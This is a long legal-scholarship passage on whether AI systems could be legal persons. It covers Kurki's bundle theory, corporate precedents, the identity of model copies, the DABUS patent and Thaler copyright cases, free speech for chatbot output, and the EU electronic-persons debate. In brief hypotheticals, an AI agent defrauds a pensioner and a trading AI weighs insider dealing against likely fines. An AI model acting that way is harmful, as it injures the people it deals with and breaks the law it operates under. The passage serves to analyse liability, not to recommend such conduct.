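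Boyle expected constitutional law to face many entities with some human attributes but not others. Corporations are the obvious precedent, but in a passage that Aqueduct Press (2011) quotes, he called the history of corporate personhood "hardly one of the Constitution's shining moments". Hubbard's article gives an example. In 1886, before lawyers had argued *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, the Chief Justice announced that the Supreme Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. The judges all thought it did but gave no reasons, and American courts still follow their view.

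Boyle returned to the subject in *The Line* (2024), after language models had arrived. He begins with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who attributed experiences to the company's chatbot. According to Duke Law's *James Boyle's new book The Line*, Boyle thinks society must now either defend or redefine the line between persons and non-persons.

The history is a good answer to the claim that only human beings can be persons by definition. It is less useful for deciding what should happen next because, like Stone's history, it includes companies as well as human beings. A machine could become a legal person as companies did, for other people's convenience, without having any of the capacities in Hubbard's test.

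### Personhood in parts

"Is it a person?" may be too crude a question. Novelli and colleagues distinguish two views of what the word means. On the singularist view, anything that can hold a single right or duty is a legal person. Laws protecting animals from cruelty would then make them legal persons, although few lawyers describe animals that way. On the cluster view, a legal person holds a large set of rights, duties and powers. The standard case is a sane adult, while children and companies each hold a reduced set.

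In *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), Bert-Jaap Koops, Mireille Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle applied the idea of a reduced set of rights and duties to software agents, avatars and pseudonyms, which act at some distance from the human beings behind them. Lawyers could stretch existing rules to cover these things, give them limited personhood combined with strict liability, or make them full persons. Limited personhood could make a program liable for its deals without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind. But somebody would still have to put up the money, as with Pagallo's digital *peculium*.

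Visa Kurki's bundle theory is the fullest version of the cluster view. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots that people believe can feel pain. If the robots can in fact feel pain, the Act gives them rights. But their owners can still sell them, so Kurki would not call them legal persons, just as American slaves were not legal persons although some laws protected them. The robots would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them and shutting one down counted as attempted homicide.

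Kurki calls the parts of the bundle "incidents". Some are passive, such as protection from violence, which an infant has without doing anything. These passive incidents depend on claim-rights, which are rights that somebody else has a duty to respect. Kurki holds that normally only a being with "ultimate value", meaning one that matters for its own sake, can have claim-rights. An AI could therefore be a purely passive person, like an infant, only if it had ultimate value. Kurki takes no position on whether any AI does.

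Other incidents are active, such as making contracts or answering for a crime, and for these an AI needs only the right abilities. Kurki thinks an AI could make a contract without experiencing anything, provided the other side could rely on it to act as agreed.

Kurki makes a similar argument about punishment. Suppose an AI that trades shares weighs the likely profit from insider dealing against the likely fine. A fine would deter it if it could own money. If it couldn't, the threat of being disabled might work, because a disabled AI can't achieve its goals. Kurki also sees problems with building AIs that never break the law. A programmer could refuse to build them that way, an AI could misunderstand the law, and a breach is sometimes harmless. For example, a hotel might break a contract by moving a family of four to a cheaper room across the road so that a party of twelve can stay together,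 leaving everybody better off.

Lawyers usually ask whether an AI used in business is a tool, a representative or a person. Kurki instead asks how separate the AI's assets and debts are from its owner's, and whether anyone else can control its decisions. A teenager's savings, for example, are separate from her father's, but he may have some control over how she spends them.

| Arrangement | Assets separate from the owner's? | Who controls the deals? | Kurki's classification |
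|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's share-trading program | No | Every deal counts as the bank's own | Tool |
| A program that represents the bank | No, or partly | The bank can escape some unauthorised deals | Representative |
| A subsidiary that the bank owns and a program runs | Partly | The program, perhaps with a board that can cancel deals | Extension of the bank |
| A company with no members, run by a program | Completely | The program alone | Legal person |

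The last row is Bayern's memberless company. Kurki doesn't judge whether American law allows it, but thinks the program would be a legal person if it did. To explain how a program that doesn't matter for its own sake could hold claim-rights, he imagines a foundation that preserves an old manuscript. Its board members may find the manuscript boring, but as administrators they still have an interest in doing their work unobstructed. An AI could take over their job and hold the same rights, which it would lose if the foundation's rules replaced it with a newer AI after five years.

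This example seems to favour Bayern's own description, in which the company is the person and the program only runs it. The foundation keeps its money, debts and purpose when the AI changes. Somebody who owed it $5,000 under the old AI would still owe it $5,000 under the new one.

The bundle theory also conflicts with some settled legal language. Kurki denies that idols and rivers are legal persons, whatever a court or legislature declares, because they do not matter for their own sake. He says the same of a company with only one owner, which he sees as a second set of accounts for that owner. But the Privy Council treated the idol in Calcutta as a legal person, and company registries routinely treat one-owner companies the same way. His theory is therefore partly a proposal for how lawyers should talk. It is most useful for getting people who propose "personhood for AI" to specify which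 incidents they mean and on what ground an AI would hold each one.

### Persons that nobody can hold to account

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against the European Parliament's suggestion of electronic persons. They accepted that personhood is divisible and that a legislature could give some of it to a machine, but argued that it shouldn't. In their view, a legal system exists to serve the persons it already recognises and to enforce weighty moral rights, with human beings preferred when rights conflict. A new kind of legal person is justified only if it serves that purpose. They argued that no robot at the time had a convincing claim to moral rights, and that nobody is obliged to build one that would. They therefore judged the proposal by its practical effects, which they expected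 to be bad for people.

Their main example is the International Tin Council, a body through which a group of governments tried to control the world tin market. It was a legal person and borrowed heavily. When the price of tin collapsed, it could not pay its debts. The creditors tried to recover the money from the member governments, but the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. The United Nations, by contrast, has money but is very hard to sue. The International Court of Justice recognised in the 1940s that the UN could bring claims against states, but took another half-century to confirm that the UN could be responsible for its own wrongs.

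Bryson and her colleagues feared that companies would use robots in the same way, giving their riskiest work to an electronic person with no money. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil" of a company and make the people behind it pay, but they do so rarely and unpredictably. If a robot acted without a human principal, there might be no person for a court to hold liable.

The Tin Council is good evidence of what happens when lawmakers create a legal person without deciding who pays its debts. It is weaker evidence against a carefully designed legal person, as they partly concede. A statute could require insurance, set a minimum fund and make the developer pay any shortfall. But every such safeguard ultimately makes a human or a company pay, so it is hard to say what the machine's personhood adds.

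Their claim that nobody needs to build a machine with moral rights is about what people should do, not what they will do, and it would not settle how to treat such a machine if one already existed. If somebody built one carelessly, Hubbard's argument would apply, and the inconvenience of recognising it as a person would be a poor reason for keeping it as property.

### Useful or deserved?

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, argued that neither of the two kinds of reason given for machine personhood is good enough. Proponents usually say that personhood would be useful, and compare an AI to a corporation. But their examples tend to involve humanlike robots, which suggests that they also think some machines will deserve personhood.

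On usefulness, Chesterman thought that writers had exaggerated the gaps in liability and that existing law could fill most of them. A legislature could turn each driverless car into a company, but this would probably benefit manufacturers and users by letting them escape some of the liability. He reached a similar conclusion about punishment, because officials can already recall a dangerous product or withdraw its licence, and engineers can correct its programming, without a criminal conviction. A fine would deter an AI only if somebody had programmed it to maximise money without regard to the criminal law.

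Chesterman considered whether AI systems might deserve personhood by comparing them with chimpanzees. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project sued in New York for the release of four captive chimpanzees. An appeals court did not dispute evidence of their intelligence and self-awareness, but refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Chesterman found this reason curious, since infants cannot bear duties either, yet are legal persons. One judge later wrote that a chimpanzee might not be a person but was "not merely a thing". Chesterman thought that if courts would not grant personhood to our nearest relatives, they were unlikely to grant it to machines.

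The chimpanzee cases are better evidence of how courts will rule than of who deserves personhood. The court reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. An AI agent can read a statute and often follow it, so it comes closer to bearing duties than a chimpanzee does. A court that applied this reasoning consistently might reach the odd result of granting personhood to a program that felt nothing while denying it to a chimpanzee.

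Chesterman's other objection was that AI systems lie on a spectrum with no clear category to recognise, and that it is hard to apply personhood to a system spread over many machines. This objection has grown stronger. His remark that general AI was still science fiction has held up less well, though he allowed that machines of comparable moral worth to humans might one day exist. He also considered a practical reason for personhood, that machines brought up inside a legal system might keep some respect for human rights if they came to surpass us. He offered this as a thought experiment, with no guarantee that machines recognised as persons would respect our rights in return.

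### What courts have looked for

Nadia Banteka, a law professor, answered the theorists on both sides by checking what judges do. For *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), she collected 53 American decisions on whether an artificial entity, such as a company or an association, was a legal person, and identified 32 conditions that the courts relied on. The most common, found in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. The next was the ability to sue and be sued, found in 40%. Autonomy, which scholars discuss at length, appeared in 2%, and intelligence and awareness hardly appeared.

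Banteka noticed that much of this reasoning is circular. A court may say that an association is a legal person because it can sue, even though the court is asking whether it is a person in order to decide whether it can sue. Some courts also asked whether the entity was made up of individuals, which is true of a company but not of a program. Banteka concluded that existing case law does not support personhood for AI and that legislators should hesitate before creating it.

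This is evidence against expecting a judge to apply Hubbard's test. The lack of discussion of autonomy and awareness is weaker evidence, because the entities in these cases were mostly organisations, whose consciousness was not in question. A court faced with an apparently conscious machine would have to address a new question, and the 53 cases would give it little help.

Someone who favours limited personhood could accept nearly all of this criticism. If statutes decide the matter, a legislature can pass one that grants limited personhood and sets up an insurance fund. If Kurki is right about deterrence, an AI that pursues goals has a reason to obey the law. But his argument assumes that disabling the AI would frustrate its goals. The threat of being disabled may have no effect if another copy would continue the same work.

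### Which thing would be the person?

In his 2015 article on robots, Calo imagined a machine that becomes self-aware and cites a Supreme Court decision calling procreation a basic civil right. It can reproduce only by copying itself, so it claims the right to make copies. The copies then ask for the right to vote. In a town of 10,000 voters, the machine could make 10,001 copies overnight and win every election. Calo asked which right the machine should lose, the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy.

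Hubbard had asked in 2011 whether each machine should have one vote if somebody could mass-produce them, whether copies would share the original's property, and whether all of them should be punished for its crime. Both writers assumed that people could at least recognise a copy. With language models, even that is uncertain, because several different things could count as a copy.

| Candidate | What it is | How many at once | What would end it |
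|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The file of numbers that training produced | One set, stored in many places | Deleting every stored file |
| A running copy | The weights loaded onto particular machines | Often a great many | Switching off those machines |
| A conversation | One exchange, including everything said so far | Possibly millions | Deleting it or never returning to it |
| A character | A recognisable personality, perhaps with a name | As many as people invent | Retraining the model or changing its instructions |

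Several running copies of a model may produce the replies in one conversation, because the company's software can send each new message, together with the text so far, to a different machine. Each copy also typically works on many users' conversations at once. Users naturally imagine a single companion who stays throughout the conversation, an impression that Jonathan Birch calls the "persisting interlocutor illusion" in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025).

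In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asked what a user is talking to. He favours something close to the conversation itself, a thread that continues from one message to the next even if the hardware changes. The weights alone are a poor candidate, since the same weights are used in many conversations at once and none of these affects the others.

Hubbard thought that a particular body would matter less to a machine's identity than to a human's, and proposed to rely on memory, behaviour and a stable sense of self. A conversation with a language model has its own memory, and the model may keep promises it made earlier in the exchange. But users can split a conversation by editing an earlier message, which leaves two continuations with the same past. Most conversations also end within minutes, too soon to meet long-term obligations such as maintaining a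 house.

Characters last longer, because a company can keep an assistant's name and manner while replacing its weights, and users may feel that they are still talking to the same individual. But the character may be as fragile as it was in Šekrst's small models, where it depended on the hidden formatting of the chat. It would be hard to hold a character to a contract if a change in formatting could make it lose its identity.

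Suppose an AI agent defrauds a pensioner and a court later wants to punish it. The conversation is over, so ending it would achieve nothing. The running copy was also handling dozens of innocent conversations, and an identical copy can replace it within minutes. Banning the character would leave the same model available under another name. Retraining the weights could make future frauds less likely, but it would alter the model for millions of people who had nothing to do with this fraud.

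To prevent fraud, the best target is therefore the weights, and the court needs an order against the developer, not the model. To repay the pensioner, the court needs a party with a bank account. A legislature could register an agent together with its funds, its records and a responsible owner, and keep the registration in force when the owner changed the model, just as a company continues to exist when its staff change. The pensioner would then know whom to sue, but the registered person would be a set of accounts and documents, with a language model doing the work.

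None of this helps if the purpose is to protect something that can suffer. In that case the right candidate is whichever one has experiences, if any does, and registering a candidate doesn't give it experiences. Deleting the last stored copy of the weights might be a kind of killing if the weights had experiences, and so might deleting a conversation if conversations had them. Philosophers can distinguish these possibilities, but they need evidence about how the models work to choose between them.

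Evidence alone will not settle which criterion for personhood to use. Novelli and colleagues point out that whether a machine is rational or sentient depends partly on how demanding a definition one uses. Many programs are rational if rationality means simple planning, but perhaps none are if it means weighing one's whole life. A philosopher can show that it is inconsistent to use the easy definition for humans and the hard one for machines, but cannot prove that everyone must adopt a particular one.

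Calo's paradox is easy to avoid for machines that are legal persons only for convenience. Anyone can found a thousand companies without harming elections, because companies can't vote. The paradox is harder to avoid for a machine that had passed Hubbard's test, since the respect for equality that justified freeing it would also seem to support its claim to a vote. Even if everyone agreed that all 10,001 copies were conscious, the town would still face a political choice between restricting their votes and restricting their numbers. Hubbard expected limits on copying to be very difficult to draft and enforce. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough storage can make another copy.

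## Court cases: machines as inventors, authors and speakers

Courts have had to decide whether a machine can be an inventor or an author. Banteka had found that American judges usually decide who is a legal person by looking for a statute. They did much the same in these cases, although a law professor who had argued for recognizing machines as inventors offered them other reasons in court.

### Who owns what a computer makes

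In its report for 1965, the US Copyright Office listed "computer authorship" among three major problems that computers had caused it (Bridy 2016, *The Evolution of Authorship*). By 1978, a federal commission had compared computers to typewriters and called it obvious that the author is whoever uses the computer (passage reproduced by Digital Law Online). Law professors still kept returning to the problem. Boyden (2016), in *Emergent Works*, calls it "a sort of copyright koan", a puzzle that trained the mind but never seemed pressing.

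Pamela Samuelson, a specialist in copyright and computers, considered who should own computer-generated works in *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986). Suppose a composer buys a program, presses a key and gets a waltz. The waltz could belong to the composer, the programmer, both of them, the computer or nobody. Samuelson generally favoured the user, here the composer, because the programmer has already earned money by selling the program and the user causes the waltz to be made. She ruled out the computer because the law grants these rights to encourage people to create things, and computers don't need that incentive.

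Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, accepted that machines don't want rewards but drew a different conclusion. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), he argued that computers had been producing inventions for decades, and that the US Patent Office had already granted patents on some of them. He wanted the law to recognise the computer as the inventor and give the patent to the computer's owner. People would then have a reason to build inventive computers, because they could sell the inventions.

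This argument supports letting somebody patent a machine's inventions, but it doesn't show that the machine has to be the inventor. A rule that treated the machine's user as the inventor would provide the same reward. Abbott's proposal has the advantage that nobody would have to take credit for work they hadn't done. The proposal would not have made the computer a legal person, because the computer would have owned nothing.

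### DABUS goes to the patent office

Stephen Thaler is the computer scientist who built the Creativity Machine, a program that reportedly produced Gillette's toothbrush. In 2018 he applied for British patents on two things he said another of his systems, DABUS, had invented. One was a food container with a fractal pattern of pits and bulges in its wall, which improves grip and lets containers lock together. The other was a lamp that flashes in an unusual rhythm to attract attention in an emergency.

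The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, a web page from Thaler's side, explains that the project filed first in Britain because examiners there can assess an invention before asking who made it. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor only after both applications had passed that preliminary check. The applications eventually reached 18 jurisdictions. Abbott's scholarship reached the courts unusually directly, because he argued the American appeals himself and was one of Thaler's lawyers in the UK Supreme Court.

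Thaler's team argued that he owned DABUS's inventions as a farmer owns the calves of his cows, and did not claim that DABUS itself had rights. His American paperwork was less consistent. He filed a document transferring to himself all of DABUS's rights as an inventor, though by his own account it had none. The law also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, so he submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf.

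In the American appeal, *Thaler v. Vidal*, the only question was whether an AI system can be an "inventor" under the Patent Act. Stark (2022), writing for the Federal Circuit, held that it cannot. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the Supreme Court had held to mean a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler pointed out that other sections use the word "whoever", which includes companies. Stark replied that those sections do not define an inventor, and that a company can infringe a patent without being able to invent anything. He called Thaler's arguments about encouraging innovation speculative, and saw no need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems.

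The British statute defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, a phrase that could be read to include a machine. Kitchin (2023), in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, relied instead on the structure of the Act. It allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a better claim, such as an employer, or to a successor of one of these, "and to no other person". Anyone else's claim must derive from an inventor who is a person. Thaler's machine, DABUS, was not a person, so he had nobody to derive a right from, and owning the machine did not give him one.

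The comparison with calves did not persuade the British courts either. It fails because only one farmer can keep a particular calf, whereas any number of factories can use the same container design. A person can own a design exclusively only if a statute grants that right, and this statute did not grant it to Thaler.

One judge in the court below, Colin Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, but thought that an applicant only has to state honestly who he believes the inventor to be, and that Thaler had done so.

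Results varied more in other countries. Most of the outcomes below are as the Project reports them. The European Commission's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) reports the Indian decision, which is newer.

| Place | Who can be the inventor? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The patent names DABUS | The office granted a patent in 2021 |
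| Australia | A human | A judge ruled for Thaler in 2021, but a larger bench reversed the ruling |
| United States | A human | Thaler lost in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | A human | Thaler lost in 2023 |
| Germany | A human, who need only have caused the invention | The top civil court sent the application back to the patent office in 2024 |
| Switzerland | Much as in Germany | A court overturned the patent office's refusal in 2025 |
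| European Patent Office | Not an AI | Thaler lost, and lost again in February 2026 after naming himself |
| India | A natural or legally recognised person | The office refused the application in 2026 |

South Africa's patent is weaker evidence than it looks, because its patent office checks the paperwork but not whether an invention is new. Managing IP's *DABUS* noted at the time that somebody could still oppose the registration. The Australian judge did give reasons. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor*, he found that Australian patent law did not require a human inventor. He also thought that naming the machine would avoid arguments about which of the many people around an AI system was the inventor. This was a sensible practical point, but his decision was overturned on appeal.

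The German approach may matter most in the long run. Suppose a drug company asks an AI agent for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the first answer works. In the United States an inventor must have conceived the invention, and it is doubtful that anyone at the company did. In Germany, according to the Project, the employee who set the agent to work could be the inventor because she caused the invention, so the company would not need to name the machine. With a patent, the company could recover the cost of clinical trials, which is the Project's main example of why patents on AI inventions are useful.

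### An inventor nobody examined

None of the main rulings decided what DABUS was or what it could do. The American patent office did not challenge Thaler's account, so the Federal Circuit had to accept it. Stark wrote that the court was not deciding whether an AI system can form beliefs. Kitchin wrote that whether DABUS had in fact created the inventions had "never been investigated", because the British patent office could not question Thaler's account. Sources also disagree about what the name stands for, though this did not affect either case. The European Commission's report expands the last two letters as "Unified Sentience", and the Federal Circuit's opinion has "Unified Science".

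The Indian patent office did examine one of the inventions, the container, and found it obvious given what was already known. British examiners had passed it at the preliminary stage. Patent offices often disagree, but if the Indian office was right, the container was not a patentable invention, whether DABUS or a person devised it.

The way Thaler presented his case also makes it a poor guide to ordinary disputes. Most people who use AI in research want the credit, but Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing, because only then would the court have to decide whether a machine could be the inventor. Kitchin remarked that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different". The law firm Burges Salmon adds that such a claim would have been less likely to become a test case.

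Thaler later filed further British applications naming himself as the inventor, on the ground that he had caused the inventions to be made, and the High Court ruled against him in 2025. The European Patent Office's appeal board had said in its first decision that an AI's owner or user could name himself as inventor, but Thaler lost there too when he did so. He had spent years telling the same offices that he had not invented anything, which probably hurt his case.

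The Artificial Inventor Project, which backed Thaler's applications, points out that he had a reason to disclose the machine's role, since lying about who made an invention can be a crime in the United States and Canada. Others had claimed before Thaler that an AI had made a patentable invention, but the Project says he was the first to disclose it during the application. If disclosure leads to refusal, later applicants will be tempted to leave the machine out, and the patent office will probably never find out. The rulings are therefore good evidence of what the statutes allow, but weak evidence of how many existing patents rest on a machine's work.

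### The picture with no author

Thaler brought a parallel case on copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the Creativity Machine as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett (2025) held for a federal appeals court in Washington that a machine cannot be an author under the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so she looked at its other provisions on authors. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children at death. The Act also treats an author as having a nationality and a home and being able to sign documents. Where it mentions machines, it treats them as tools with owners. The Copyright Office had required a human author since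 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress knew this when it used the word "author" in the Act three years later.

One of Millett's reasons goes beyond the wording of the Act. Co-authors must intend to combine their work, and she wrote that "machines lack minds and do not intend anything". The court did not rule that AI has no mind. It heard no evidence on the point, and Millett said that no single item on her list was essential to being an author. She used the list, and the old commission's description of computers as an "inert instrument", to show what Congress had in view in 1976. That would be a poor description of today's AI agents, but the case depended on what "author" meant when Congress passed the Act.

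Millett conceded that an author need not be able to own the copyright. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books by married American women, although the law barred the women from owning the copyrights. Thaler wanted a similar arrangement, with one party as author and another as owner, but the comparison did not help him because the women were human.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, and the Copyright Act treats an employer as the author of what employees make. Balkin had thought courts could extend this rule to pictures made by AI, but Judge Millett refused to do so. The Act says an employer is "considered" the author, and she read that word as passing on rights in something a human had already made.

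On incentives, the U.S. Court of Appeals (2025) sided with Samuelson in substance. It said Thaler had not explained why denying authorship to machines would reduce original work, since machines "do not respond to economic incentives". Abbott, who was arguing the case, had never said that they did. His argument was about the people who build them, and the court answered it separately by saying that those people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI's help. The court thought Congress could address machines that do respond to incentives, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, if anyone builds one.

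*Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*, a critique written for AEI, reads the rulings as assuming that only humans can truly create. That describes the trial judge, who had called human creativity essential to copyright, more accurately than the appeals court, which left the question about Data open. The appeals court also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, so Congress may be free to change the rule.

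The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision standing but does not endorse it. In his petition, Thaler had framed the issue more broadly than the appeals court did, asking whether copyright can cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (The Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). That would include many pictures made by typing a one-sentence prompt and accepting the result.

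The appeals court did not decide the cases that matter to most people, in which a human claims authorship of work made with AI. Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself by failing to raise it with the Copyright Office, so the court called disagreements about how much a human must contribute "neither here nor there". The Office has refused to register a comic book's AI-generated images even though a human applied as the author. If the Office is right, the answer to Samuelson's question about who owns the waltz is often that nobody does. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* called Thaler's case easy and predicted that it would have little practical effect, since an applicant can usually name a human as the author.

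### Free speech without a speaker

In *Siri-ously?*, Massaro and Norton (2016) argued that American law has moved a long way from treating free speech as a right that belongs to a speaker, and that it contains surprisingly few barriers to protecting a machine's speech. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and does not specify whose. Courts often protect speech because listeners benefit from hearing it, or because they distrust a government that decides what people may hear. Neither reason requires the speaker to be human, and companies already have free speech rights.

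In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the rights of the Americans who were to receive the mail, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had any right to send it.

Massaro and Norton thus built their case on the kind of instrumental argument Solum had set aside. If speech is protected for the sake of listeners, that protection can also give way when listeners need protecting. A legislature might, for instance, require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, or forbid it to deceive people, where a human speaker would be unrestricted. Massaro and Norton accepted this, and said that thinking about AI might be a reason to reconsider the theories that led to such a result.

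They had in mind "strong AI", machines that really think and may have no identifiable human behind them. In a sequel, *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski said that they were making no claim about the state of technology and wanted to show a "surprising lack of humanness" in the law. Their argument doesn't require a thinking machine, because a listener can learn from a program that understands nothing, just as a reader can learn from a railway timetable. It therefore applies to language models now, whatever one believes about their minds. But the situation in which no one can be identified behind the machine has not come about, because most chatbots are run by large companies that have speech rights of their own to claim.

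Bartow (2017) reviewed the sequel in *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?* and recalled the late scholar Edwin Baker's view that the First Amendment's central purpose is human liberty. On that view, the lack of humanness would be a fault in the doctrine, not a reason to extend it. Salib (2024) attacked the conclusion more directly. He argued that a chatbot's developer does not know what it will output about, for example, medieval plumbing, and is not trying to say anything on the subject. The user is asking for something new, not stating it. Salib concluded that nobody communicates anything when the chatbot answers, so there is no speech to protect. He was worried about safety, because if a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a law against particular content, such as instructions for making a weapon, would usually need an exceptionally strong justification.

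Salib seems right about the developer, at least for most answers, but his argument is less convincing about listeners. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, the ban would harm the people who wanted to read the criticism, and it would harm them just as much if nobody had "communicated" it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) defends protection for AI output using two doctrines, the right to receive information and editorial control. Barthold argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails, much as an editor chooses what to print. The comparison fits a company's decision that its chatbot should refuse to praise terrorism, but it fits the answer about medieval plumbing badly, because an editor normally reads an article before publishing it.

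Courts have so far settled little of this. The Character.AI case ended without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech, and its facts were about as unfavourable to a free speech defence as they could be. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for libel over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the host stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had not believed the story, and partly because the host had not shown that the company was at fault. These are ordinary libel questions, and the court could answer them by looking at what the journalist believed and what the company had done.

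In both cases a company was defending itself, so neither judge had to consider whether to protect a machine with no human speaker behind it. A closer test of Massaro and Norton's argument would involve a model that anybody can download, running on a server whose owner nobody can find. If a state ordered internet providers to block the model because of its output about the governor, its users could sue and would have to rely on their own right to listen, as the addressees did in *Lamont*.

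## Legislative records: from Europe's electronic persons to American bans

The court that refused to treat Thaler's machine as an author left Congress free to change the rule. A legislature can make almost anything a legal person by passing a statute, as New Zealand's did for a river. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for an official study of legal personhood for robots, and since 2022 several American states have passed laws to prevent it. The drafts, hearings and votes give some evidence of whether legislators used the scholarship.

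### Electronic persons

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. In January 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI, led by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. The group's first text, the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), listed six options for compensating people harmed by robots. The last was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations".

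The European Parliament adopted a more cautious version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, in February 2017. It asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the six options. Electronic persons would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause", but the text no longer mentioned their rights. It also stated that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". Gizmodo overstated this by writing of "a proposed EU law", since nobody had drafted one.

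The two versions differ in other ways that affect who pays.

| Subject | Draft of May 2016 | Text adopted in February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | A status with rights and obligations | A status for paying damages, "in the long run" |
| A robot that learns more for itself | Other parties become less responsible | Its trainer becomes more responsible |
| Strict liability | The general rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to assess |
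| The robot's fund | Could also receive payments for the robot's services | No mention of such payments |

The second row shows a complete reversal. Under the draft, a company could have reduced its own responsibility by building a machine that was harder to control.

Parliament wanted to make sure victims received compensation. It reasoned that under existing rules, a victim can sue a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. But if a robot makes its own decisions, those rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible". Matthias had described this responsibility gap in 2004. The argument is weaker than it looks because, as Parliament itself noted, the law can also hold manufacturers and owners strictly liable, whether or not they could have foreseen the harm.

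An electronic person would need money to pay damages, so the proposal depended on the funds and insurance elsewhere in the list. Suppose a delivery robot has a fund of €50,000 and does €80,000 of damage to a shop. Under one option in the draft, the shopkeeper could claim only what was in the fund, and would lose €30,000 however rich the robot's owner was. The limit did not apply to injuries. The adopted text kept a version of this option, offering limited liability to owners and manufacturers who paid into a fund. Compulsory insurance, the first option on the list, could have paid the shopkeeper without creating a new kind of person.

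Parliament was also thinking of machines with bodies, and asked the Commission to define a smart robot partly as having "at least a minor physical support". An AI agent that empties a customer's bank account by mistake might not qualify, unless the data-centre computer it runs on counts as physical support.

### The scholarship behind the resolution

The resolution's footnotes cite EU laws, Asimov's laws of robotics and a 1950 declaration on European unity, but no legal scholarship. Its opening refers to a study by Parliament's own science office on the ethics of robotic systems. The draft says the working group consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" but does not name them. Some of the ideas are close to earlier proposals. A public register that shows the size of each robot's fund resembles Karnow's Turing Registry, and a fund that collects a robot's earnings resembles Pagallo's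 digital *peculium*. The documents cite neither Karnow nor Pagallo, so the similarity does not prove that the drafters had read them.

The committee commissioned one legal study, the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. In it, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, assessed the draft and advised against electronic persons. In a passage that Out-Law quotes, she called it an error to assign the status of a person to "a non-living, non-conscious entity", because it would lower human beings to the rank of machines. Parliament kept the option of electronic persons, but the members dropped the reference to robots' rights after receiving her study. The documents do not record whether she had persuaded them.

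### The experts' letter

Nevejans next tried to persuade the Commission, which was preparing a strategy on AI. In her appeal for signatures, published in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she warned that the strategy might include legal personality for robots. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed her open letter by April 2018, and 257 people had signed by 8 June. Euronews (2018) quoted their view that this legal status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

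The letter considered three models for an electronic person and rejected all of them. If robots were like natural persons, they might claim human rights, such as dignity or a fair wage. If they were like companies, human beings would have to represent and direct them. If a trust held their assets, a human trustee would still be in charge.

The first objection fits the 2016 draft better than the adopted text, which no longer mentioned rights. A legal person also need not have human rights to dignity or wages, as companies do not. Scholars had already questioned the premises of the other two objections. Bayern had argued that a company can run without human members, and Solum had imagined a trust without a human trustee. But those two objections are good ones against the proposal as a way of compensating victims, because if a human has to manage the robot's money, the law can make that human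 or their employer responsible for paying.

Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports that the signatories also thought Parliament had overestimated robots. The criticism was fair in 2018 but is much less persuasive now that AI agents can do long and complicated jobs without supervision. The better reason to oppose electronic persons was that manufacturers might use them to escape liability. That danger is at least as great with capable machines, because companies will give them more important work.

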